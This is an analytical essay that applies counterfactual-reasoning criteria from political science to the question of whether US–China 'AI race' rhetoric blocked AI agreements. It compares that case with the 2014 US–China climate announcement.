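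Fearon thinks this goes too far, because an event that had to happen can still cause other events. So a realist who calls race talk inevitable has not answered the critics. The realist also needs to argue that without the talk, something else that affects the outcome would have changed. Fearon expects small causes, such as a single policy decision, to meet the cotenability requirement more easily than big ones, such as nationalism. By that standard, a claim about the effect of one speech is easier to defend than a claim about the effect of a decade of rivalry.

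### Six criteria

Most later writers start from the criteria for judging counterfactuals that Tetlock and Belkin listed in their 1996 edited book, *Counterfactual Thought Experiments in World Politics*. In *Squeezing Water out of Stones*, Virmajoki (2020) examined each criterion and disputed parts of the list. In *Counterfactuals, Causal Inference, and Historical Analysis*, Levy (2015) revised the list for historical case studies.

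1. Clear antecedent and outcome. The analyst states exactly which fact changes and what changes with it. Levy illustrates this with the murder of Archduke Franz Ferdinand in Sarajevo in 1914. The archduke might have survived because the gunman missed, because the gunman killed only his wife, or because nobody tried to kill him at all, and Austria-Hungary might have reacted differently in each case. "No war" could also mean no war that summer or none for years.
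2. Cotenability. The principles that connect the antecedent to the outcome must be consistent with each other and with the antecedent. Virmajoki disputes the last part. If a culture of 1,000 bacteria doubles every hour, it cannot contain 8,000 after two hours, yet anyone can work out that 8,000 would have become 16,000 an hour later.
3. Minimal rewrite. The antecedent should change as few well-established facts as possible. Putting Al Gore in the White House in 2001 takes only a few ballots in Florida. Levy contrasts this with the claim that a democratic Soviet Union would have avoided the Cold War, since whatever made the country democratic by 1945 would have changed a great deal besides. Virmajoki replies that a far-fetched change can still identify a real cause, but agrees that it is harder to evaluate without similar cases for comparison.
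4. Fit with theory. The connecting principles should agree with well-established theories. International relations has few of these, and Tetlock and Belkin themselves found it disturbing that each school of thought could produce its own favourite counterfactuals. A realist and a critic of race talk can each imagine a version of 2024 that agrees perfectly with a theory.
5. Fit with statistical generalisations. Scholars have based counterfactuals on the pattern that democracies rarely fight each other, although others dispute the samples, the definitions and the possible confounders. Levy asks what statistic could settle whether President Gore would have invaded Iraq. He would also accept other evidence, such as case studies of leaders' beliefs.
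6. Testable further implications. A connecting principle should predict something about real cases other than the one it was meant to explain. This helps to exclude accidental patterns. Virmajoki owns only Adidas shirts, but one gift from a Nike store would end that regularity. If hostile language keeps governments away from talks, it should do so on subjects other than AI as well.

The historian Paul Schroeder pointed out a problem with the minimal-rewrite rule. A major change to history disturbs too much, but a minor one may explain too little. Levy answers that small events sometimes have very large effects, as the archduke's murder did. He also thinks a small change with no effect is informative, because it suggests that larger forces produced the outcome.

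According to Levy, an option that leaders did not take makes a good antecedent for a counterfactual if they came close to choosing it or overlooked it by accident. An option they rejected because it would have lost them support at home does not count as a minimal rewrite of history. This makes the case harder for critics who say that American politicians avoided a deal for fear of looking weak on China, because their counterfactual has to change the voters or Congress as well as the politicians' decision.

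### Short chains, detours and rival histories

Levy also sets requirements for what happens after history branches, including a short chain of events from antecedent to outcome. *What's So Different about a Counterfactual?* (Lebow, 2000) shows why with a deliberately far-fetched example in which Mozart lives to 65 and prevents both world wars and the Holocaust. Mozart has to survive and invent a new style, other artists have to adopt it, Romanticism has to fade, and politics has to follow art. If each of these five steps has a probability of one half given the steps before it, the whole chain has a probability of 0.5⁵, or about 3 per cent.

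The same arithmetic can favour a broader claim, that the two countries would have reached at least one of several agreements. If ten different agreements each had a separate five-step route with that 3 per cent chance, the chance of at least one agreement would be 1 − (1 − 0.5⁵)¹⁰, or about 27 per cent. This holds only if the routes are independent. If they all begin with the same unlikely step, such as Beijing deciding to trust Washington, having ten of them raises the chance much less.

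Levy also asks analysts to look for anything that would return history to its original course, including people with a motive to do so. Some historians treat the Vietcong attack on the American base at Pleiku in 1965 as an important cause of American escalation in Vietnam. McGeorge Bundy, the national security adviser, said that "Pleikus are like streetcars", meaning that another would soon come along. If he was right, escalation required an incident, but a different one would have led to the same result.

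Lebow and Levy draw opposite conclusions about 1914. Lebow argues that if the archduke had lived, the growth of Russian power would have forced Germany to adopt a more defensive strategy by 1917, making war much less likely. Levy finds this future so plausible that he thinks German leaders would have foreseen it. They would then have had an even stronger reason to fight before 1917, and their own actions would probably have led to war anyway.

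An agreement can be delayed and still be reached, and early progress toward one can be lost. Biden and Xi agreed on the nuclear pledge at Lima rather than at Woodside, which was a delay at most. If officials had held a second round of AI talks in the autumn of 2024, the change of president in January 2025 might still have interrupted them, leaving the record of 2025 much the same.

Levy's final test of a counterfactual is to compare it with its strongest rival. Frank Harvey did this for the common belief that Gore would not have invaded Iraq. He studied Gore's beliefs, his likely advisers, public opinion, American intelligence failures and Gore's likely dealings with Saddam Hussein, and concluded that a Gore administration would probably have gone to war too. Many people had debated how much George W. Bush's personality mattered, but few had examined Gore. People who blame a particular politician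 for the AI race likewise need to consider what that politician's likely replacement would have done.

### Are the criteria too strict?

Lebow thinks many of the usual criteria are unworkable in the study of politics. International relations has no established laws from which to derive a counterfactual. Most theories in the field deal with large structures, such as the balance of power, which a small change to history cannot alter. A scholar who insists on both a good theory and a small change may therefore have nothing left to study. The most believable small changes, such as an illness, a wrong turn or an undelivered message, come from outside political theory.

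Lebow is equally doubtful of Fearon's later proposal to consider only causes close to their effects in time and space. To apply that rule, a researcher would already need to know how the causes work. Lebow quotes the political scientist Steven Weber: "If we knew this, we would no longer need counterfactuals."

He proposes eight criteria instead. He keeps clarity, cotenability and the minimal rewrite, although he would accept several small, realistic changes in place of one unrealistic one. On fit with theory, he asks only that analysts state the theories, findings or assumptions they rely on, so that readers can judge them.

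The other four criteria concern side effects and probability. Analysts should check that whatever brings about the supposed change does not undermine the argument. Lebow's example is the claim that if Richard Nixon had won the 1960 election, he would have bombed the Soviet missiles in Cuba in 1962. A president that hawkish might well have sent American forces to support the Bay of Pigs invasion in 1961, and if they had overthrown Fidel Castro, there would have been no communist Cuba to host the missiles. Analysts should also trace the other effects of the change, consider later events that might reverse it, and remember that a chain of events quickly becomes less probable as steps are added. They should say whether they are predicting one particular world, a set of worlds with something in common, or only a world different from the real one.

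Lebow's list is more practical, but it doesn't make the critics' task much easier. He relaxes the standards because he values counterfactuals mainly for opening people's minds and finding gaps in theories. He says validation matters when the aim is to test a proposition, and the claim about threat narratives is a causal proposition. He also admits that his criteria can rule out poor counterfactuals but cannot validate good ones.

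Lebow and Levy also both reject a rule that the historian Niall Ferguson proposed in the 1990s, that historians should consider only alternatives that people at the time considered and put in writing. Lebow points out that this would exclude accidents and impulsive decisions, and that Ferguson broke the rule himself. Ferguson claimed that a larger German army might have prevented the First World War, although the German chancellor never seriously considered the plan to add 300,000 men. Ferguson also left out how Germany's rivals would have responded. Lebow notes that if France and Russia had each added half as many soldiers, the German generals would have been in the same position as before.

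Ferguson's rule is too narrow to be a requirement for AI agreements, but it is a sensible place to start. A draft that officials discussed is much better evidence that an agreement was possible than a proposal that only outsiders made.

### Evidence from inside the decision

Levy recommends combining counterfactuals with process tracing, which means using documents and testimony to follow the steps from a supposed cause to an outcome. Evidence is useful in this dispute if it would look different depending on whether threat narratives stopped an agreement or the agreement would have failed without them.

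| Evidence | If the framing stopped it | If it would have failed anyway |
|---|---|---|
| Negotiating instructions | Officials approved the terms and later withdrew them because of how a deal would look | Officials ruled out the terms from the start |
| Internal objections | Opponents feared that voters or Congress would see a deal as weakness | Opponents cited a weapons programme, secrecy or the lack of verification |
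| Timing | Work stopped soon after a speech or strategy paper, with little else changing | Work stopped after an election, an arms sale or new chip controls |
| The other government's papers | Officials privately named the race talk as their reason for refusing | Officials named Taiwan or chips and ignored the speeches |
| Similar proposals elsewhere | The government accepted the same terms from a friendlier country | The government refused the same terms from everyone |

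No single line of the table would be decisive. Work on an agreement could stop after a speech because leaders had already made the decision that the speech announced. A government might accept terms from a friendly country mainly because it trusts that country to keep them, not because of the language used. Several kinds of evidence supporting the same conclusion would be much more convincing, especially if they came from both Washington and Beijing.

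An official's memo opposing a deal because China would use it to get ahead would be especially ambiguous. A critic could read it as a product of rival-threat framing, and a realist could read it as an accurate judgement of the danger. To decide between these readings, historians would need to know whether the official held this view before the race talk spread, or privately favoured the deal and gave way to the prevailing mood, which would be the strongest evidence for the critics.

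One obvious test is to find out why the Woodside pledge on autonomous weapons is missing. If both delegations had agreed on a text, the drafts should show who removed the pledge and when, and whether the Pentagon objected in order to protect its Replicator drone programme.

Even good archives may not show why leaders acted as they did. Lebow and Janice Gross Stein searched archives in four countries for a book on Cold War crises and interviewed former policymakers on several sides, but found no hard evidence of the motives for some of John F. Kennedy's and Nikita Khrushchev's key decisions. Khrushchev had told different officials whatever he thought would win their support. Lebow adds that researchers using process tracing often cannot determine which of several causes mattered most, or whether one of them would have been enough on its own.

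Archives can also overturn a widely believed counterfactual. After the Cuban missile crisis, former officials and many scholars argued that Khrushchev would not have sent missiles to Cuba if Kennedy had acted more decisively the year before. According to Lebow, this view became conventional wisdom and influenced later policy, including the intervention in Vietnam. Soviet evidence from the Gorbachev era suggested instead that Khrushchev sent the missiles secretly because he overestimated Kennedy's resolve and feared that the American navy would stop the ships. Current accounts of why Beijing stayed away from AI talks come mostly from public statements and outside observers, so they could be just as wrong.

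### How experts judge alternative histories

Knowing how events turned out makes it harder to remember that they were ever in doubt. The psychologists Baruch Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth demonstrated this hindsight bias with President Nixon's visits to Beijing and Moscow in 1972. They asked people before the visits to estimate how likely various outcomes were, and afterwards to recall their estimates. People tended to remember giving higher probabilities than they had to events they believed had happened. For AI, hindsight bias favours the realists, because an agreement that was not reached soon seems to have been impossible.

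Philip Tetlock and Lebow found that experts' judgements can also move in the opposite direction. They divided foreign-policy experts into three groups and asked how inevitable the outcome of the Cuban missile crisis had been. The first group received only the question. The second was also told about three moments when the crisis might have taken a different turn, and the third was given an argument that each of those turns was plausible as well. Experts who received more detail about the alternatives thought the outcome had depended more on chance.

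The wording of the question also affected the experts' answers. Tetlock and Lebow asked them when some peaceful end to the crisis had become inevitable, and when every more violent end had become impossible. Logically, the two questions have the same answer, but the experts saw substantially more room for chance when asked about the violent alternatives, even though they answered both questions close together.

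Lebow regards this kind of exercise as a cure for hindsight bias, but it works by exploiting another bias, the tendency to overestimate how likely vivid scenarios are. He describes an earlier experiment in which people read stories about patients' lives after therapy and then judged those outcomes more likely, even after learning that the stories were invented. A detailed article about missed chances for AI cooperation could affect its readers in the same way. The two experiments with foreign-policy experts can't show which group judged the missile crisis best, because they can't show how close it came to war.

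Prior beliefs also influence which alternative histories experts accept. In a survey that Lebow reports, the international relations specialists with the most faith in theories were the most dismissive of plausible alternatives and the most likely to suggest later events that would have led back to the actual outcome. Tetlock (1998), in *Close-call counterfactuals and belief-system defenses*, found that professional observers of world politics resisted claims that something had almost happened when the claims threatened their favourite theories. They welcomed such claims when their own forecasts had failed, because a forecast that nearly came true could count as almost right. Experts who predicted an AI agreement that never came therefore have a reason to believe one nearly happened, and experts who think rivals cannot cooperate have a reason to deny it.

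In *Did Sino-American Relations Have to Deteriorate?*, Scoblic, Karvetski and Tetlock (2021) tried to measure how much turning points in US–China relations matter to the people who argue about them. They interviewed 15 experts, read the work of many more, and sorted American opinion into four schools by their views of China's intentions and capabilities. They then estimated the probability each school would give to five possible futures, which made 20 forecasts. They repeated this for four imagined changes to the past, such as the United States not invading Afghanistan and Iraq, or pressing Taiwan more consistently to prepare its defences, which produced 80 new forecasts.

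Few of the forecasts changed much. Among those most worried about China, the estimated chance that it would lash out militarily within ten years fell from 39 to 32 per cent on the assumption that Taiwan had prepared better. No forecast went from likely to unlikely. Scoblic and colleagues suggest that many famous turning points were not turning points, and that hawks and doves each prefer counterfactuals in which their own advice would have worked.

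This pilot study gives realists only modest support. Its numbers are the researchers' estimates of what each school would say, and they describe beliefs about China rather than what would have happened. The four changes it considered did not include how American leaders talked, and none of the five futures was a specific agreement on AI. The course of a relationship may also be much harder to change than the date of one meeting.

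### What each side has to show

The claim that agreement would have failed anyway is also a counterfactual, though realists sometimes treat it as the cautious default. It assumes that without race talk, something else would still have prevented agreement. A realist has to name that obstacle, show that it did not depend on race talk, and explain why it did not also prevent the agreements the two governments did reach. General rivalry is a weak candidate, because it was present at Lima and in Washington in September 2026. A specific obstacle, such as the lack of any way to inspect military software, is a better candidate for agreements that need inspection.

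Critics have to explain why friendlier language would have produced the agreement they have in mind, and why the next quarrel over chips or Taiwan would not have stopped it a month later. More examples of hostile speeches won't help them explain either point, because realists already agree that the speeches were hostile.

Scoblic and colleagues observe that people who state their causal claims beforehand find it harder to explain away awkward facts. Both sides could do that now for the Woodside pledge. A critic could agree to give up the example if the drafts show that the pledge failed because of Replicator. A realist could agree to concede the example if it turns out that Pentagon officials accepted the ban on its merits and dropped it for fear of looking soft on China.

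## Could the threat narrative have been absent?

Critics who say the threat narrative prevented agreements have to imagine a world without it. How much that world's history would differ from ours depends on where the narrative came from. If a few companies invented the AI race with China to win contracts, a few different decisions might have prevented it, but if the narrative grew out of the rivalry between the two countries, the rivalry would have to be different too.

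### Who promoted the race

The most detailed account of the narrative's origins is the 2026 paper by Ó hÉigeartaigh, Liu, Coleman Snell and Shakeel Hashim behind Liu's article in Transformer. They trace American fears of losing an AI race to 2017, when China's State Council published a plan to make the country a world leader in AI by 2030. Companies soon used those fears to seek public money and argue against restrictions. Also in 2017, Sam Altman of OpenAI told American intelligence officials that China had started an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that his company needed billions of dollars in public money to keep up. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg warned senators, who were questioning him after a scandal over Facebook users' data, that restricting technologies such as facial recognition would leave America behind its Chinese competitors.

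In 2021, the idea gained official backing from the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI), a body created by Congress and chaired by the former Google head Eric Schmidt. *A Strategy for Competition and Cooperation*, a chapter of its final report, urged the government to "embrace the AI competition and organize to win it" and proposed a regular, high-level dialogue with China on AI and other new technologies. Another chapter, *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Risks Associated with AI-Enabled Warfare*, called for Washington to press Beijing and Moscow to promise that only humans would authorise the use of nuclear weapons.

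The commissioners opposed a global ban on autonomous weapons, partly because they distrusted Russia and China. The Arms Control Association's *AI Commission Warns of Escalatory Dangers* quotes their view that commitments from either country "likely would be empty ones". Critics of race talk would expect such distrust to count against a ban. But the commissioners also expected autonomous weapons to bring substantial military benefits, which would have been a reason to refuse a ban even with a partner they trusted. The later outcome at Lima was consistent with their advice, as Biden and Xi agreed on nuclear weapons but not on autonomous ones.

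After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, a more specific story spread in Washington, in which AGI might arrive soon and suddenly and the first country to build it might gain lasting dominance. Werner (2024), in *The AI Arms Race Isn't Inevitable*, noticed that in two years leading AI companies and their investors had gone from promising to benefit all of humanity to warning about China.

Aschenbrenner made the fullest case in *The Free World Must Prevail*, the chapter of *Situational Awareness* about China. His main analogy was the 1991 Gulf War, in which an American-led coalition with a technological lead of 20 to 30 years destroyed the world's fourth-largest army in 100 hours of ground fighting. The coalition lost 292 people and Iraq lost between 20,000 and 50,000. Aschenbrenner thought that a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be just as decisive. He called hopes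 for a safety treaty "fanciful", because governments that took AI seriously enough to fear it would also see how much they could lose by coming second. His argument that the race rules out agreement depends on how much he thinks the winner would gain.

Five months later, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *2024 Report to Congress* (2024) called for a "Manhattan Project-like" programme. It recommended that Congress fund multiyear contracts with AI companies, with the stated aim of "racing to and acquiring" AGI. Commissioner Michael Kuiken told Axios (2025) that everyone seemed to be heading towards AGI and that it was critical for the United States to move first.

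In early 2025 the Trump administration asked for comments on its AI Action Plan, which it had yet to write. OpenAI's reply mentioned China more than 30 times and used it to argue for faster data centre construction, more government use of AI and looser copyright rules. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* finds the same theme in the replies from Anthropic and Google. Yet several officials and advisers in the Trump administration reject the premise that AGI is close. Liu quotes Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser, calling the idea of imminent AGI "a distraction, harmful and now effectively proven wrong". David Sacks, then in charge of AI policy at the White House, defined winning as having the world run on American technology. The administration therefore had its own version of the race, which was about market share and did not depend on AGI.

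### Did the narrative describe something real?

Ó hÉigeartaigh, quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025), has called the race for global dominance largely "a fiction". In his view, almost nobody outside the West promotes the strong form of the story, and many of its promoters profit from it. Liu's article supplies evidence about China. The AI+ Initiative, Beijing's most comprehensive AI strategy, mentions neither AGI nor superintelligence, and the government has made no concerted effort to centralise computing power, which a serious state AGI project would need. The Chinese developer Zhipu AI has raised about $2 billion in total, while Microsoft alone has invested $13 billion in OpenAI. Rendall and colleagues also think that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence.

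Others think the rhetoric reflects real stakes. He and Heeks (2025), in *Analysing the US-China "AI Cold War" Narrative*, found that securitization largely drives talk of an AI cold war, because officials and commentators regard technology with both civilian and military uses as key to national security. Ó hÉigeartaigh himself once put more weight on real developments. Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2018), in *An AI race for strategic advantage*, warned about race rhetoric but wrote that it "also reflects real shifts in strategy", including China's announced ambitions.

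These views conflict less than they seem to. China was competing for economic and military strength through AI, but there is little public evidence that it was racing to AGI. This lack of evidence is a good reason to doubt what Altman told the intelligence officials. It is a weaker objection to Aschenbrenner, who was predicting what Beijing would do "if and when" it took AGI seriously, so an earlier Chinese plan that leaves out AGI doesn't refute him.

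The profits help to explain why some people promoted the race so loudly, but they do not settle the matter either, because a company can profit from a true warning. Liu accepts that some promoters sincerely believe what they say. Werner criticises the rhetoric but shares the belief that AI is too powerful to let rivals take the lead.

### China's own security framing

Chinese leaders were treating AI as a security matter before the AGI story spread in Washington. *Securitization of Artificial Intelligence in China* (Zeng, 2021) argues that the central government framed AI this way to mobilise local governments, companies, intellectuals and the public. Zeng links this framing to old anxieties about technological backwardness and to the need to protect the regime.

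According to *ChatGPT as a security threat* (Zeng, 2025), ChatGPT's success made people in China anxious about losing ground to the United States and about threats to the official ideology, and the government responded with rules for generative AI. The product itself caused this anxiety, so Beijing would still have worried about what a chatbot might tell its citizens even if OpenAI had launched it without ever mentioning China.

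Chinese writing on military AI is less aggressive than American warnings might suggest. In *The US Factor in Chinese Perceptions of Militarized AI*, Zeng (2025) found considerable admiration for American leadership and more interest in catching up than in overtaking. This supports the critics, since a country trying to catch up is not obviously seeking dominance. But trying to catch up could make an agreement harder, because a government that is behind has a reason to refuse any limit that would keep it behind.

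China's security concerns have also restricted contact. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* cites a Reuters report that Beijing has told leading figures in its AI industry to avoid travelling to the United States. In 2021 the NSCAI commissioners wrote that China had for nearly a decade resisted American attempts to set up a strategic security dialogue, although they saw growing Chinese interest in talks about military AI. This resistance began long before the AGI story reached Washington, so the story cannot have caused it.

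Each country's framing may still have strengthened the other's. Werner describes a feedback loop in which American talk of winning everything pushes China to speed up, and China's progress then seems to justify the talk. If that is right, less race talk in Washington would have somewhat reduced alarm in Beijing, though it would not have removed the Party's fear of losing power.

### Three ways to rewrite history

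A counterfactual without the threat narrative could change very little or a great deal.

| Rewrite | What changes | What stays fixed |
|---|---|---|
| (a) No promotion of an AGI race in 2023–2025 | Companies and advisers argue for their policies on other grounds | Chip controls, Taiwan, the wider rivalry and China's own security framing |
| (b) Narrower reasons for the October 2022 chip controls | Officials speak only of weapons and never of keeping a lead | The controls and their cost to Chinese companies |
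| (c) Mild rivalry | Quarrels over Taiwan, trade and technology are small, and there are no chip controls | The technology, competition between companies and the difficulty of inspecting AI |

### (a) Nobody promotes an AGI race

For any single speaker, leaving out the threat narrative would have been a small change. Amodei warned in 2017 that a race between the United States and China could create "the perfect storm for safety catastrophes", as the analyst Paul Triolo recalls in The Cairo Review. By 2025, Triolo writes, Amodei had become a staunch supporter of winning that race. He could have kept his earlier view without any other facts about the world being different.

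It is much harder to imagine everyone keeping quiet. Samm Sacks, of the think tank New America, told Liu it was an "open secret" in Washington that attaching the word China to any proposal would get it done. Werner thought rivalry with China was essentially the only theme that could win AI companies support from both parties. As long as invoking China brought political support, another company could have started doing it. Scale AI, which sells AI to the military, was already telling Congress that China was outspending the United States, and it won a Pentagon deal worth $249 million in 2022. The success of the Chinese company DeepSeek in January 2025 would have started some talk of a race even if no lobbyist had mentioned one. Rewrite (a) is therefore cotenable for a few people, but for the whole industry it requires some change in what Washington rewards.

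The dates also limit what removing the threat narrative could have achieved. Aschenbrenner published his essay in June 2024, the call for an AGI programme came three days after the Lima meeting, and the White House released the Action Plan in July 2025. All three came too late to explain why Biden and Xi announced no pledge on autonomous weapons at Woodside in November 2023.

Earlier lobbying might have led officials to see China as a threat. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026), a study of Senate hearings in 2023 and 2024, describes an "AI nationalism" built on the belief that American companies' work promotes the country's values and interests. Companies may also have persuaded officials in private. Axios reported in January 2025 that every background conversation with Biden's top officials "came back to China". But officials had their own reasons to think about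 China, so the remark does not show that companies gave them the idea.

The most plausible gain from rewrite (a) is regular contact during the 2025 gap. Incident notification might also have come before September 2026. Even these gains are uncertain, because the Trump administration's idea of the race did not depend on AGI and the trade war would have continued.

For anything more ambitious, at least three obstacles would have remained.

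- Congressional hostility to China. All 12 members of the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission approved the 2024 report, whose introduction covers Taiwan, the war in Ukraine, trade and clashes with Philippine ships, but mentions AI only once, in a list of industries. When Trump allowed Nvidia to sell its H200 chips to China in December 2025, Senator Elizabeth Warren was among those who accused him of "selling out" national security, as Babic and Wong (2026) report.
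- Chip controls. The first wave came a month before ChatGPT, as Williams (2025), in *Winning the Defining Contest*, points out, and so before the lobbying that rewrite (a) removes. Rhodium Group's *The Real Stakes of the AI Race* describes a "snowball effect", in which harsher American measures drive China to look for leverage elsewhere, possibly around Taiwan.
- Weak verification. The NSCAI commissioners called arms control for AI weapons "currently technically unverifiable" in 2021, and Rendall and colleagues note that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles. The British institute Chatham House adds that China cannot accept inspections that would open its confidential models to outsiders.

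### (b) The chip controls come with narrower reasons

This rewrite changes even less, because the official reasons were already fairly narrow. The title of the October 2022 rule refers to advanced computing, chipmaking and supercomputers, but does not mention AI. According to Triolo, the government justified its controls by citing Chinese companies' links to the military and the danger that supercomputers would help model weapons. The broader reason came mainly from Sullivan, who had said weeks earlier that America needed as large a lead as possible, and it is easy to imagine that he had not said this.

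A narrower explanation of the controls would also have been unlikely to have much effect. The controls would still have cut off a whole country's access to the most advanced chips, and Beijing could have judged their purpose from their breadth. In Geneva, the Chinese delegation objected to the restrictions, which would have been the same. Beijing might well have reacted differently if the controls had been as narrow as the explanation, but that would have required changing the policy as well as the wording.

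Triolo describes an alternative with a real change of framing. The chip controls grew partly out of an idea among AI safety researchers that governments could prevent dangerous uses of AI by restricting computing power. In 2021 and 2022 the concern was misuse in general, and officials then turned the idea against China in particular. A government that had kept treating the danger as shared would have had to explain why the largest American computing centres needed no limits. It might have limited them or dropped the idea. Either way, the chip controls would have been different, so this is no longer rewrite (b).

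Narrower reasons for the chip controls could have helped indirectly. A president can more easily defend selling China some chips for civilian use if the stated aim is to keep chips out of weapons programmes than if it is to keep a lead, because under that second aim every chip sold counts as a loss. That would have made issue linkage easier, meaning the trading of concessions on different subjects, such as some civilian chips for a second round of AI talks. Rewrite (b) might therefore have helped with regular contact. But American officials refused to discuss the controls in both 2024 and 2026, and the rewrite gives them no reason to start.

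### (c) The rivalry itself is mild

If the rivalry were mild, most of the political obstacles would disappear. Congress would have less reason to punish a president for dealing with Beijing, there would be no chip controls to protest against, and few people would listen to the race story. Regular contact, joint declarations and incident notification would all be easy to arrange. Notification would be less useful, though, because a channel for explaining that a malfunction was not an attack matters most to countries that expect attacks.

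Even without a threat narrative, the United States and China might not have agreed to verified limits. Chatham House argues that the United States has no incentive to restrict its AI companies through an international agreement, because it can regulate them at home if it chooses. That reasoning doesn't depend on hostility to China, and the United States has not accepted verified limits with its allies either. A milder rivalry would make inspectors more welcome, but they would still need a way to inspect a model without exposing its secrets.

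The larger problem is explaining how this milder world could have come about. By 2023 the two countries disagreed about Taiwan, the South China Sea, trade, human rights and Russia's war in Ukraine. Removing those disagreements would require different leaders or different national interests, probably from well before ChatGPT. As with Levy's democratic Soviet Union, hardly anything else could then stay fixed, including who invested in the AI industry, where its researchers worked and which chips they could buy.

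Rewrite (c) also cannot isolate the effect of the framing, because it removes the rivalry too. Suppose, to invent some numbers, that a regular AI dialogue in 2025 had a 20 per cent chance of happening in the real world, 30 per cent with the same rivalry but no race talk, and 80 per cent with neither. Rewrite (c) would then raise the chance by 60 percentage points, 10 from removing the race talk and 50 from removing the rivalry. A critic who compared only the real world with rewrite (c) might credit all 60 points to friendlier language.

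Rewrites (a) and (b) are believable, but they leave Congress, the chip controls and the lack of verification in place. Rewrite (c) removes the political obstacles, but only by removing the rivalry, which the critics' claim must hold fixed. The critics could combine (a) and (b), so that Amodei keeps his 2017 view and Sullivan never mentions a lead. That history is still believable and might have brought earlier talks or an earlier incident channel, but it offers no comparable route to verified limits.

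## What does the 2014 US–China climate announcement show?

Fearon's alternative to imagining a different history is to compare real cases. Climate change is a useful one because it involves the same two governments. In Beijing on 12 November 2014, Barack Obama and Xi Jinping announced targets for limiting their countries' greenhouse gas emissions. Relations were getting worse at the time, and *How a deal was sealed*, by Goodell, quotes the China specialist Orville Schell, who saw them on a "downhill slide". Beijing suspected a long-term American plan to contain China, and Washington worried about China's growing strength. But American officials described climate change as a danger to everyone, not as a race that China might win. If that framing explains the agreement, the critics have a real example of what AI diplomacy might have achieved.

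### From Copenhagen to Beijing

The two countries had long opposed each other on climate. The 1997 Kyoto Protocol set emission targets for developed countries only, and the US Senate would not accept a treaty that left out developing countries, above all China. In the last months of George W. Bush's presidency, senior Republicans and Democrats opened a secret channel to Beijing. They had a draft memorandum by March 2009, but the two governments had still not signed it when Taipei Times (2009) reported on the channel in May. The report gives no reason, so the draft does not quite count as a near miss.

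The Copenhagen climate conference that December almost collapsed over who would check emissions. Todd Stern, Obama's climate envoy, describes this in an interview, Georgetown University's *Todd Stern* (2019). China had never agreed to any international review of developing countries' own reports. Obama walked unannounced into a meeting of the Chinese, Indian, Brazilian and South African leaders, and after most of an hour they accepted "international consultations and analysis" of each country's report. The full conference took note of the accord but did not adopt it.

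In June 2013, Obama and Xi made progress on a smaller subject. Meeting at Sunnylands in California, they agreed to work with other countries to phase down hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), gases used in refrigerators and air conditioners that strongly warm the climate. A global phase-down could prevent emissions equal to about 90 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide by 2050, or about two years of the world's emissions, according to the White House's *United States and China Agree to Work Together on Phase Down*. The presidents could use an existing treaty, the Montreal Protocol, which had already phased out similar chemicals.

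In January 2014 Secretary of State John Kerry asked Stern what should come next. Someone on Stern's team suggested that the two presidents jointly announce their targets for the 2015 climate conference in Paris. Stern doubted that China, which usually negotiated alongside other developing countries, would want to appear with the United States. He raised the idea in February with his Chinese counterpart, Xie Zhenhua, and Kerry raised it with Xi. John Podesta, Obama's adviser on climate, told Goodell that the Chinese found it interesting but were not eager.

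In March, Obama sent Xi a private letter that covered climate as well as North Korea and the South China Sea. In June, his Environmental Protection Agency proposed the Clean Power Plan, which would cut power plants' carbon emissions to 30 per cent below 2005 levels by 2030. The plan gave American negotiators a domestic policy to point to. A few weeks later, Chinese officials still thought a deal would have to wait until 2015. Obama sent a second letter in September, and that month Vice-Premier Zhang Gaoli told him in New York that Xi had decided to go ahead.

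China presented its numbers only in the last week of October. The Americans wanted China's emissions to peak before 2030, but learned that the Communist Party's Standing Committee had already approved 2030 as the date. They also pressed China to publish an internal goal for non-fossil energy, and China eventually agreed. In return, the Americans accepted wording that kept a distinction between the duties of developed and developing countries.

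In his interview in Dialogue Earth's *Climate targets will drive sustainable development, says China's chief climate negotiator*, Xie instead begins the story with Zhang proposing a joint statement to Obama in September, and doesn't mention the earlier months of American persuasion. Each version suits the person telling it, because the Americans wanted credit for the deal and most Chinese media opposed foreign pressure on China to adopt tough goals. But Xie says that each country was to decide its own targets from the start, and the failed American attempt to change the 2030 date supports this.

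### What the two presidents announced

| | Target | Further effort |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Emissions 26–28% below the 2005 level in 2025 | "Best efforts" to reach 28% |
| China | Carbon dioxide emissions peak around 2030 | "Best efforts" to peak early |
| China | Non-fossil sources supply around 20% of primary energy by 2030 | None stated |

In the *U.S.-China Joint Announcement on Climate Change* (2014), each country only "intends" to reach its targets. Goldsmith (2014), in *The U.S.-China Climate "Deal" Does Less Than Has Been Hyped*, concluded that the text creates no obligations, not even soft ones. He also pointed out that neither country's intention depends on the other's.

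According to *Anticipating COP 21, The US-China announcement on climate change* (2015), Xie expected China's next two five-year plans to include the targets, which would make them legally binding within China. He also defended the word "around" as a sign that China would promise only what it could deliver.

The 2014 announcement is a joint declaration, the third level on the scale used for AI agreements. It is more specific than the Lima statement on nuclear weapons because it contains numbers and dates, but it has no provision for verification. China also did not say how high its emissions would peak.

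### Why both sides could agree

China had domestic reasons to burn less coal. Goodell cites a study that attributed 1.2 million premature deaths there in 2010 partly to air pollution. Xie said that with smog already so bad, continuing the old pattern of growth would leave "society as a whole discontent", and that the government wanted tough targets to force economic reform. He had a motive to present the policy as China's own choice, but an outsider, Lisa Williams, reached a similar conclusion. In *China's climate change policies*, she found that the main reasons for the policies were energy demand, smog and economic restructuring, and that international image mattered less.

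American negotiators took advantage of this by trying to convince Chinese officials that cutting carbon would clean the air and make the government more secure. Max Baucus, the US ambassador, told Goodell that without a solution Chinese leaders would face "a social revolt". Chinese leaders may therefore have been persuaded by a danger at home, even though the published text is about a danger to humanity.

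Obama also wanted his target for domestic reasons. Congress would not pass a climate law, so his officials chose a figure they thought they could reach with existing law and executive action.

Such motives can reduce the need for verification. Suppose cutting emissions costs a country *c* and brings it benefits *d* at home, such as cleaner air, and *g* from slower warming. If its rival does not cut as well, the country also suffers a competitive loss *r*, for example because factories move abroad. It should still cut if *d* + *g* > *c* + *r*. Xie was in effect saying that *d* was large. When this condition holds, a country has little need to verify what its rival does, because it would cut anyway.

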